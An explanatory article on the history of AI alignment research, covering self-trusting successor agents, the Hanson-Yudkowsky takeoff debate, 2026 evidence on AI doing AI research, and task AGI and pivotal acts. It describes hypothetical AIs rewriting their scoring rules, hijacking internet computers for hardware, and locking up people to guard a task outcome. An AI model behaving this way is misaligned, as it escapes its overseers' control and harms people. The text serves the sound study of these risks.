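Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each one trusts the next, so the trust never runs out. But it covers only statements saying that some computer-checkable condition holds at every step, such as "The AI does not destroy the world at any time." It does not cover "Somebody eventually presses the button," because a finite wait can never show that statement to be false.

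Many goals can be rewritten to fit if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Suppose the first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, and no step can score more than 1. After ten steps, all the remaining steps together add at most 1/1024 to the total. A claim that one plan beats another over an endless future then becomes a series of finite calculations, each with a known limit on how much the remaining steps can add. The agent can keep proving such claims about its successors indefinitely, provided it can compute the scores and weights. Fallenstein and Soares still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

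*Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a later MIRI workshop, reports that participants found the remedies "by no means satisfactory", even though these dealt with both the obstacle and the paradox. Those were the only test problems anyone had, so it was hard to see what was wrong with the remedies. MIRI also supported an effort to build this kind of reasoning into HOL, a program that checks proofs, and said in comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the work had been "slow going".

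The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* is more dismissive of the problem. It argues that an agent that acts on its proofs already believes, outside its logic, that they are true, and can extend that belief to any proof in the same system, whoever found it. This lets a parent trust a child that acts only on *T*. But a child that builds its own successor based on the same outside belief is relying on more than *T*, so the parent needs a further belief to cover that, which recreates the ladder of systems in another form.

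*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows a similar problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory, computer science and philosophy, which become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to its own beliefs. It offers two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

### Replacing certainty with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof and does not apply to an agent that reasons only with probabilities. Such an agent needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, including statements about its own program. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed one, called logical induction, in 2016.

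The method works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit from a limited stake. If the market kept pricing statements at 40 cents while predicting that it would price them at 70 cents next year, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying now and selling then, so such gaps must eventually close. In the long run, the method's current probabilities agree on average with those it expects to assign after more computing. It also becomes almost certain that its proof system will not produce a contradiction within any length of proof that it can specify.

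So a reasoner can learn to trust its better-informed future self without proving that this self is always right. This is the closest anyone has come to the trust that Vingean reflection requires. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how wrong the early prices can be. The method is also far too slow to use, and it describes beliefs without settling how an agent should act on them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* list includes a 2018 post entitled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

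Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sought tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. An agent that chooses all at once what it will do in every possible situation has no reason to modify itself, as long as the world does not reward or punish it for how it thinks. That result is easy to prove, but such an agent violates the Vingean principle, because it has worked out everything its later self will do.

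An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic, but its decisions can work against each other. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other press is red, it expects to win $4 by pressing red and $2 by pressing green, so it presses red. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues had to assume that such problems do not arise. They called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's own decisions are good. They describe their theorems as sketches that are far from practical advice.

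### When an agent keeps its own goals

The work above concerns whether an agent can justify trusting its successor. An agent might also have a reason to give its successor different goals. In 2016 Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues worked out when an ideal agent, one that computes every expected value perfectly, would do this.

Take a gardening robot that gets one point for each healthy tree and can keep 50 trees alive. It has the option of replacing its scoring rule with one that awards 1,000 points whatever happens, after which it would have no reason to water anything. The outcome depends on how the robot evaluates the future:

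- If it uses whichever rule it will have by then, the change is worth 1,000 points against 50, and it makes the change.
- If it uses its present rule but overlooks the effect on its own behaviour, it expects 50 trees either way. It has no reason to avoid the change and might make it by accident.
- If it uses its present rule and foresees that it would stop watering, the change is worth nothing and it keeps its rule.

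Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Yudkowsky's argument about the programmer who wants to delete one of an AI's goals therefore holds for an agent with both properties and fails for one that lacks either. Designers cannot count on intelligence alone to keep goals stable, so they have to build the agent to evaluate the future in this way.

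Under the theorem, an agent keeps a bad goal as reliably as a good one. The theorem also offers little assurance about an agent that makes mistakes. If a robot misjudges one change and adopts the wrong rule, it will evaluate its next change by that rule, so it has no reason to switch back.

### What the formal work takes for granted

The proof results assume that someone can write the goal down. Fallenstein and Soares give their agent an exact definition of expected utility in set theory, and that definition contains nearly everything the agent knows about the world. If the goal were badly specified, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that pursues smiley faces, a successor built to pursue it could still pass the proof test.

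They also assume that change happens in code. The parent can reason about its successor because it can read the successor's program and see that nothing happens without the verifier's approval. In a trained neural network, no line of code acts as a verifier.

The most disputed assumption was that trust should require proof. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that AI had advanced by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about its surroundings must first assume how likely different surroundings are, so its conclusions are no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Fallenstein and Soares agreed that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they thought it suited source code, where an agent might want very high confidence. Such confidence matters more for a self-improving AI than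 for people, who trust their own future judgement without proof but do not repeatedly rewrite their brains. If each of the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of keeping them intact throughout would be only 37%.

High confidence may still be unattainable because searching for provable improvements takes too much computing. Yampolskiy judged brute-force search, which tries every possible program up to some length, to be optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. He cited Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who thought that only experiment was tractable.

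Language models have made part of this easier, since they can write proofs for a simple program to check. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language that can rewrite its own rules if each change comes with a proof that existing programs will behave as before. One proposed change lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts it because (+ 1 2) still gives 3, but rejects a change that would double every result. The rules for accepting changes can themselves change, but only if another checker one level up accepts the change.

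This is close to the suggester and verifier of 2014, and it works because people can state "existing programs behave as before" exactly, which nobody has done for human values. For AI systems built on large models, trust in a new version depends on tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that changing how a system improves itself can invalidate the checks it passed before.

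## Why a self-improving seed stopped being the expected route

MIRI's researchers wrote proofs about programs that rewrite their own code because Yudkowsky's best guess was that the first superintelligence would be such a program. He expected each improvement to help the program make the next, all inside a single project and too fast for the rest of the world to keep up. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that AI would make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. The two argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008.

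### One project or a whole economy

MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to improve the whole set over many rounds and keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools improve one another, sometimes very quickly for a while, but such bursts usually run out. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

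The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team build computer tools and use them to build better ones. By 1968 his team had shown a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team broke up. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some key idea. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time, and that no small team has them all.

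Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Each invention gave other inventors something to build on. If AI companies also copy each other and buy each other's parts, the whole economy speeds up together, and no single machine has to be trusted with control of the world.

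Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He guessed that a computer gave its user perhaps a 10% advantage. Hanson found this absurdly low for a modern office worker, but Yudkowsky meant only gains that went back into making better tools. He wrote that things might have gone differently if every mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky's larger argument was that earlier progress came from processes that stayed mostly the same, while an AI that redesigns its own thinking changes the process itself. Natural selection improved brains over hundreds of millions of years without becoming much better at selecting, and progress was slow. Human brains then improved technology for thousands of years without changing much themselves, and progress was roughly exponential. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, describes the work of human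 engineers. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once the computers being improved did the research.

### What happens at *k* = 1

Suppose people make 100 improvements to an AI, and each improvement lets the AI find *k* more. If *k* is 0.5, the AI finds 50, then 25, then about 12, and the total, including the first 100, approaches 200. For any *k* below one, the total approaches 100/(1 − *k*), which is 1,000 when *k* is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit. The tenth round brings 259 improvements and the fiftieth brings 11,739.

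Yudkowsky's example of a low *k* was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Run on itself, it might become 20% faster and use the time it saves to look for more speedups. By his simplified arithmetic, the next version would be 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8%, with the total gain levelling off at 25%. Eurisko, the self-modifying program he had cited as a warning in 2001, beat human players at a war game and rewrote some of its own rules, but it also stopped finding useful changes, even with Lenat's help.

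An AI just below the threshold might cross it by acquiring more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already had in mind, but that took over poorly defended computers on the internet or rented a bigger cluster. Each later improvement would then run on much more hardware and lead to more improvements in turn, just as a neutron is more likely to cause fission in a larger pile of uranium.

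Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. Growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish by exactly the right amount, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". One reader asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff while admitting that nobody could calculate the course of a fast one. He answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit Earth.

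But the size of the gap depends on how long a round takes. When *k* is 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes about seven hours if a program edits its own code in one-hour rounds, and nearly two years if each round is a three-month training run.

### Intelligence from data and computing power

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Nate Soares and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, later explained why Yudkowsky had bet on a seed. Neither neural networks nor any other approach worked well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who understood it could then write a small, clean program and let it do the hard work of improving itself.

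Researchers then got capable AI without that understanding. In 2012 the AlexNet team used graphics chips to train a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. The chips let them build a far larger network than before and train it in a week. For years afterwards, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, and most gains in ability depended on that growth.

Neural networks get their skills from gradient descent, which adjusts their weights automatically, rather than from code that programmers write. A model that read that code would learn how its developers had trained it, but very little about how it thinks. Studying its own weights would not help much either, since they are as opaque to it as they are to people.

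This removes the fastest part of the seed AI story, in which a seed could find a flaw in its reasoning, fix the line of code responsible and be smarter moments later. To get a much more capable language model, a company usually needs better data, more chips or better training methods, and then a training run that may last months. A program in a basement would have to buy or hijack a great deal of hardware to grow. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996, though he called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

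*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through the 2008 debate and checks its predictions against what had happened by about the time of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Most of the clear ones concern how AI would be built:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI come from entering facts by hand, as in the Cyc project? | Almost no chance | A promising approach | Language models far surpassed Cyc |
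| Will AI or a computer copy of a human brain come first? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI, with brain copies still far off |
| Can projects use each other's improvements? | Hardly, because their designs differ too much | Yes, as designs converge | Most projects use one design, the transformer, and improvements spread |
| What drives progress? | Better algorithms, far more than hardware | Hardware and a mass of detail | Growth in computing power, with algorithms also important |
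| Does AI need what humanity already knows? | A good design can rediscover much of it | Very much | Language models learn from human text, while game-playing programs sometimes do without |

The scorer judged that Hanson did somewhat better overall, but commenters disputed some of the rows. One pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and that language models have no good way to share what they have learned except by training on each other's output, both of which are close to what Yudkowsky predicted. Another thought Yudkowsky clearly won on how soon AI would arrive and how general one design could be, and Hanson just as clearly won on computing power, capital and large projects that sell to the world.

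The points Hanson got right matter more for the choice between the two alignment plans. If progress needs expensive hardware and spreads between companies, developers get a series of models and have time to examine each one. The points Yudkowsky got right are weak evidence about whether developers will have that time.

### What AlphaGo Zero settled

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, strongly supported his view. It played the board game Go better than any earlier program and was trained without any human games. A single neural network suggested moves, a look-ahead procedure played out their consequences, and training then shifted the network towards the moves that had turned out best. After three days of playing against itself, the program was superhuman.

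In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and improved as a result. As he read Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent such rapid gains, and a single laboratory was not supposed to get far ahead of the market. Computer Go also went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

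Hanson answered that he had never denied that simple, general tools could beat people at particular tasks. Computers have sorted lists better than people for decades, linear regression predicts better than people in many fields, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. His claim was about systems as broad as the world economy. He expected these to need complicated combinations of many tools, so finding one more would not let its discoverer overtake everyone else. He accepted that neither view was easy to prove wrong. He also thought that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, an estimate that now looks far too long.

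Hanson and Yudkowsky could each later cite language models as evidence. A single network of fairly simple design writes code, translates and answers legal questions, which makes it more general than Hanson expected one tool to be. But its abilities come mainly from learning a large part of what humans have written, knowledge that Yudkowsky thought a good design could do without. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because Go has exact rules and a program can play any number of games against itself. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, started from records of human games, though OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another such game, learned by playing against itself.

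### What Yudkowsky had said about neural networks

The record does not support the common criticism that Yudkowsky simply dismissed neural networks and bet on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules. In a 2008 post he wrote that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. One critic remembered him saying on Facebook in 2015 or 2016 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was not the royal road to general AI. In January 2026 the critic found the old comments, saw that he had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat his account as unreliable.

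His defenders say that he objected to neural networks because they were too opaque to be made safe, and that he was wrong mainly about when they would succeed. Soares and Bensinger do not think he meant to write every rule by hand. His best guess was a system that would look small and well understood compared with deep learning systems, and such a system could still make extensive use of learning and probability.

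Yudkowsky has said that he argued in 2008 for simple designs that generalise widely, on the ground that humans design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars. The writer who scored the debate searched all of its roughly 700 pages and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to do something like biology research would be able to learn many other jobs, but a very complicated system could also have that breadth, so this is not an argument for simple designs.

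Soares admits that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015 he put the chance that it would lead all the way to general AI at 10% to 40%. This evidence suggests that Yudkowsky did not rule out neural networks. He expected researchers to first find an approach they understood, so he worked out alignment methods that depend on understanding the AI's goals and code.

### Did the argument ever need a seed?

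In 2022 Soares and Bensinger went further and argued that the seed AI had never been the important part. They said that MIRI had talked so much about recursive self-improvement because it was answering Ray Kurzweil and Hanson. Kurzweil, a futurist, expected Moore's Law to continue at its old pace even after AI could do AI research. Hanson thought that the power lay in human culture, and that a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Soares and Bensinger said the conclusion that mattered was still true: a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans "in the dust".

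They did accept one large change, which is that people might stumble into building an AI that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. If its mind is a huge tangle of weights, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. So the danger remains, and it might come from an AI that cannot edit itself at all.

A reviewer of the post objected that this rewrites history. The Singularity Institute had wanted to build a seed AI, and said so on its website in 2006. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky joked that it was the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The reviewer is right about the plan, but the argument can still hold without it, because a superintelligence would be no less dangerous for having come out of a training run.

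Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that their disagreement had moved but not gone away. He did not think *k* = 1 was an important threshold. He saw AI research as one of many things people do, and expected AI to become good at it at about the same time as at other work, with a fair number of tasks automated earlier. Machines would automate some parts of a research project while people still added value in the rest. On this view, *k* passes one well before anything dramatic happens, because better AI already makes it easier to build better AI. The process speeds up over years, and people can forecast it from trends.

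Christiano predicted that AI systems would do AI research much as people do, by programming and running experiments, with many attempts and small steps. He expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. The most capable systems would come from large laboratories with computing budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

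He then asked why aligning future AI would not resemble aligning the AI that already exists. Developers would have to align both the systems that do the research and the systems they produce. If the research systems are trained networks that work alongside people, developers could test alignment methods on them long before superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's picture, most of the dangerous change happens after a threshold, in systems unlike any that people have practised on.

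Soares answered that his view did not rest on recursive self-improvement. Natural selection had slowly improved apes until they crossed some threshold, after which culture and science, which are neither natural selection nor self-modification, drove further progress. He expected AI to cross similar thresholds. He thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean design than in a huge opaque model, and might not matter until after the most dangerous period. He apologised for perhaps conflating the self-improvement threshold with the others.

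A supporter of Soares's view added that an AI that can do one science might gain the others almost at once. Humans never evolved separate abilities for physics, chemistry and computer science, yet all three advanced rapidly within a few centuries.

By 2022, one of MIRI's leading researchers no longer relied on the idea of a self-improving seed, and the dispute was about whether AI would improve smoothly or in jumps. Christiano could extrapolate from trends, while Soares relied largely on an analogy with human evolution. Human evolution is a single case, and natural selection was not optimizing for intelligence.

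### AI at work on AI

By 2026 the question of *k* had returned, because AI had started to do a visible share of AI research. But people mean different things by recursive self-improvement. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote in an update (METR, 2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for full autonomy. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it even where humans still do almost all of the work.

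*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks the narrower question of whether progress would speed up by itself if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. On one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

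Finding better algorithms affects the search for further ones in two ways. It uses up the easy discoveries, which slows the search, and it produces more capable models, which help with it. Economists measure such effects with elasticities, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Effects along a chain multiply, and separate routes add up. In an invented example, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% directly. It also makes models 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Because this is below one, efficiency keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. If models became useful enough to turn the 0.8% into 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without outside help.

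Improvement continues below this threshold, though more slowly, whereas it stops below Yudkowsky's. Growth above the threshold may not last, because the elasticities can fall as some input runs short. For example, models might lack the taste to choose good research questions, or researchers might run out of chips for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues at METR roughly estimated how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. By this estimate the feedback is too weak so far, but they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

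The index had already sped up. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. But that was when developers began training models to reason at length and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A new training method can raise the growth rate without any help from automated AI researchers.

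The companies' own evidence on the feedback is more direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from earlier in 2026, describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also tested taste by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

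Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. The news site The Next Web reports a share of 80%, and The Decoder reports more than 90%.

But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes 40% of a research project and AI does it instantly, the project goes only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Further speedup depends mostly on whether AI can also choose and interpret the experiments, so Claude's progress at picking the next step is better evidence about *k* than its share of the code.

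METR also measures the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone, based on how long they would take a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Anthropic reports, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. According to The Next Web, the doubling time has fallen from seven months to roughly four. Like Epoch AI's index, this trend shows that models are improving faster, but not how much of the gain comes from AI's own research.

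The 700-fold gain in efficiency since 2019 gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2008 position in the argument over algorithms and hardware. It matters for takeoff because software can change faster than factories can build chips. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow that growth.

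### Which of the 2001 premises came back

Yudkowsky's 2001 argument started from a takeoff lasting weeks or hours. None of the 2026 evidence supports a takeoff that fast, because developing models still requires training runs and experiments that take time. But a rapid acceleration of the kind METR researchers could not rule out might leave time for only a few generations of models, whereas Christiano described AI research speeding up over years.

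The premise that an AI controls its own redesign has partly returned. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and so helps build its successors, but it works under people's direction and does not redesign itself. A company's staff can still inspect a new model or decline to train one. How much these options protect them depends on whether they understand the AI's contributions, which gets harder as the AI does more of the work.

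The 2001 argument also assumed that people would lose the ability to correct the AI, and that most possible goals are bad for humans. The danger of bad goals never depended on self-improvement, so it remained after the move to trained networks. The assumption about losing control could become true again if people were no longer involved in AI development. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace. Rare cases of misalignment might then pass from model to model, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development before that point.

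In that scenario, people would again have to get an AI's values right in advance, as Yudkowsky said in 2001. They would have until they handed over the research, and they could learn from the models built before then.

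## The limited-task AI as a middle target

MIRI gave up on putting humanity's values into the first AI about ten years before Anthropic described that scenario. In the mid-2010s its researchers began to aim for a task AGI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do.)

Yudkowsky and his colleagues explained the new target on Arbital, a website for teaching technical subjects. *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. A sovereign, by contrast, acts on its own to pursue long-term goals for the world. One example is a superintelligence running CEV, which would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

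MIRI kept CEV as a possible later target. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests it as a goal that everyone in a project might accept for their second AI, and says the first should probably be a task AGI.

### Why MIRI lowered its target

Rob Bensinger, after a short conversation with Yudkowsky, later reported two reasons for the change. First, deep learning had become the leading approach, and it produced systems far harder to analyse, predict and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. Second, AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to work out how to extrapolate one person's wishes and how to combine those of billions of people fairly, as CEV requires. The first AI therefore had to do the minimum that would stop other AIs from destroying the world six months later, leaving the rest for later.

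MIRI had anticipated some of this. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, guessed that the fastest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. He contrasted this with autopilot software, whose designers choose a structure that lets them guarantee limits on its behavior.

By 2017 MIRI's staff also expected AGI sooner. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo, which beat the best professional Go players with existing methods and a great deal of computing power. The staff therefore lowered their estimate of how many new ideas AGI would need. They still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI arriving after 2035, but they shifted their planning towards AGI that resembled the machine learning of the time. Soares expected only "limited" progress that year on Vingean reflection,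 the study of how an agent can trust a smarter successor.

People who were there date the change of target differently. Bensinger tentatively places it around 2016, but Soares skimmed his account and said it didn't quite match his own memory. MIRI's published definitions place the change roughly between December 2014 and July 2016. In 2014 MIRI replaced the name "Friendly AI" with "alignment", a term the computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed. Its research agenda that December called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. In its July 2016 agenda, "aligned" meant aligned with the interests of the operators, which is much closer to what a task AGI needs.

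### What makes a limited task easier

Suppose people ask an AI to cure a type of cancer. If a promising drug turns out to cause infertility, the AI can stop and ask whether that is acceptable, provided it recognises that the question is open. It needs only enough skill in biology to find a cure, so its designers can try to hold its abilities at that level, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The job also ends once there is a cure. The designers have to explain what counts as a safe cure, which includes not killing the patients, but not everything that matters to people.

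Arbital gives four reasons for thinking a task AGI would be easier to build safely. Together, these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

It is hard to define a task so that an AI will finish it and stop. An AI that scores a point for every pink car will never finish painting. An AI that scores one point if a particular car is pink, and nothing otherwise, may also keep going. After painting the car it might be 99% sure of its point, and it could raise that to 99.99% by adding more coats, guarding the garage and locking up anyone who might repaint the car. MIRI's researchers wanted an AI that would paint the car and then stop, which they called mild optimisation and listed as an open problem. Limiting side effects is similarly difficult. Yudkowsky warned that an AI naively told to have little impact might rearrange the whole universe to minimise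 its impact.

*Minimality principle* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a more general rule, that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world. Yudkowsky measured a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it requires. A plan with alarming machinery may be safer than one whose steps look harmless but require the AI to think deeply about human psychology. For the same reason, an AI might be allowed to search for ideas within one field during routine work but need its operators' permission to search across every field at once.

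### Pivotal acts

A safe AI is of little use if another project releases a dangerous one soon afterwards. MIRI therefore wanted the first task AGI to perform a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By 2021 researchers mostly used the term for an event that ends the threat from dangerous AI or greatly improves the odds of ending it.

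The definition is deliberately strict because almost any useful work can seem relevant to humanity's survival after enough steps of argument. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck until an ace appears, where red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. Raising the red share of the aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

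Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as events that are not pivotal. This strict standard also rules out some very safe AIs, such as one that can only report which statements from a list, chosen in advance, have a proof that a simple program has checked. Such an AI could hardly harm anyone, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable.

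Arbital's most detailed example of a pivotal act involves a task AGI that understands materials very well but hardly models human minds. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs accurate copies of them at high speed. They copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so the copies do nearly two hundred years of work in a week. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer have to hurry.

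Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he says he does not advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would need. He uses it to test proposals, because many alignment methods look good until someone asks whether they would work on an AI capable of such an act. One participant in MIRI's discussions remembers suggesting that an AI could simply earn billions of dollars. The others replied that the act had to be much bigger.

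Yudkowsky also argues that no weak pivotal act exists. If an AI too weak to be dangerous can do a task, then either people could already do it without the AI, or doing it will not stop other projects. This is a strong claim about all possible plans, and his main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. The argument also assumes that competitors follow closely. He guessed that two years after the first project gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Governments could in principle prevent that by agreement, which MIRI later came to favour.

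### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky reduced the problem to a test that involves almost no moral philosophy. An AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else.

No one knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that could do it would have to be extremely capable. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its developers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, without seizing territory to protect the strawberries, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it lets its developers correct it or shut it down and helps them do so. MIRI's researchers thought this task covered all the main obstacles to a pivotal act.

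Critics doubted that the task was as simple as it looked. One pointed out that "without undesirable side effects" leaves much unspecified, because deciding which effects are undesirable takes much of what people know about their own values. The critic added that what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical definition, so an AI that finds out what people want could be easier to build. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is learning human wishes at a safe level of intelligence and having the result still hold at a dangerous one, while the people who judge the result can be fooled. He considered this much harder than training an AI to be corrigible.

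Bensinger conceded that a task AGI might turn out to be harder in principle, but argued that developers with only a year or two to get a system working might manage a limited one and not CEV. He also thought that a sovereign AI built in a hurry and 95% right would carry a far greater risk of a future full of suffering than a strawberry-making AI built the same way.

### Does a genie need its master?

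In the comments on Arbital's page on task AGI, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AI that works from instructions. Christiano accepted that people might build such an AI, but he did not see why they had to keep giving it instructions.

Yudkowsky described a limited-task AI that takes short-term orders, describes its plans for people to check and tries to disturb little else. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign, an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run, would be much harder to build. He also gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty is in getting an AI to do, and keep doing, anything its makers specify, in which case a sovereign might be only 1% harder.

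Christiano proposed a third design, the "pseudo-genie". It starts from any genie that is safe when people answer its questions. The designers then change it to ask a person only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what the person would say.

Christiano expected a genie to fall far behind AIs that did not wait for people, because it needs a human decision at every medium-term or long-term choice. To decide well, people will want advice from other AIs, which will need human decisions of their own. If each question raises ten more, one decision will require a thousand answers after three rounds.

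Christiano also thought the change would reduce safety only slightly. If the human behaves sensibly, he argued, a pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only when the original genie would have, or when it makes a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong. For example, an AI does not need a complete theory of human values to predict that he would not give an instruction that would lead to his own death. Most other errors would lead the AI to do something people didn't quite want, which they could then correct. He set aside one worrying exception, an AI that believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human.

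Yudkowsky mostly accepted that a genie with accurate predictions could be converted in this way, but he doubted that the first genies worth building would predict people accurately when it mattered most. An AI can make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, and he wanted to begin with an AI like that.

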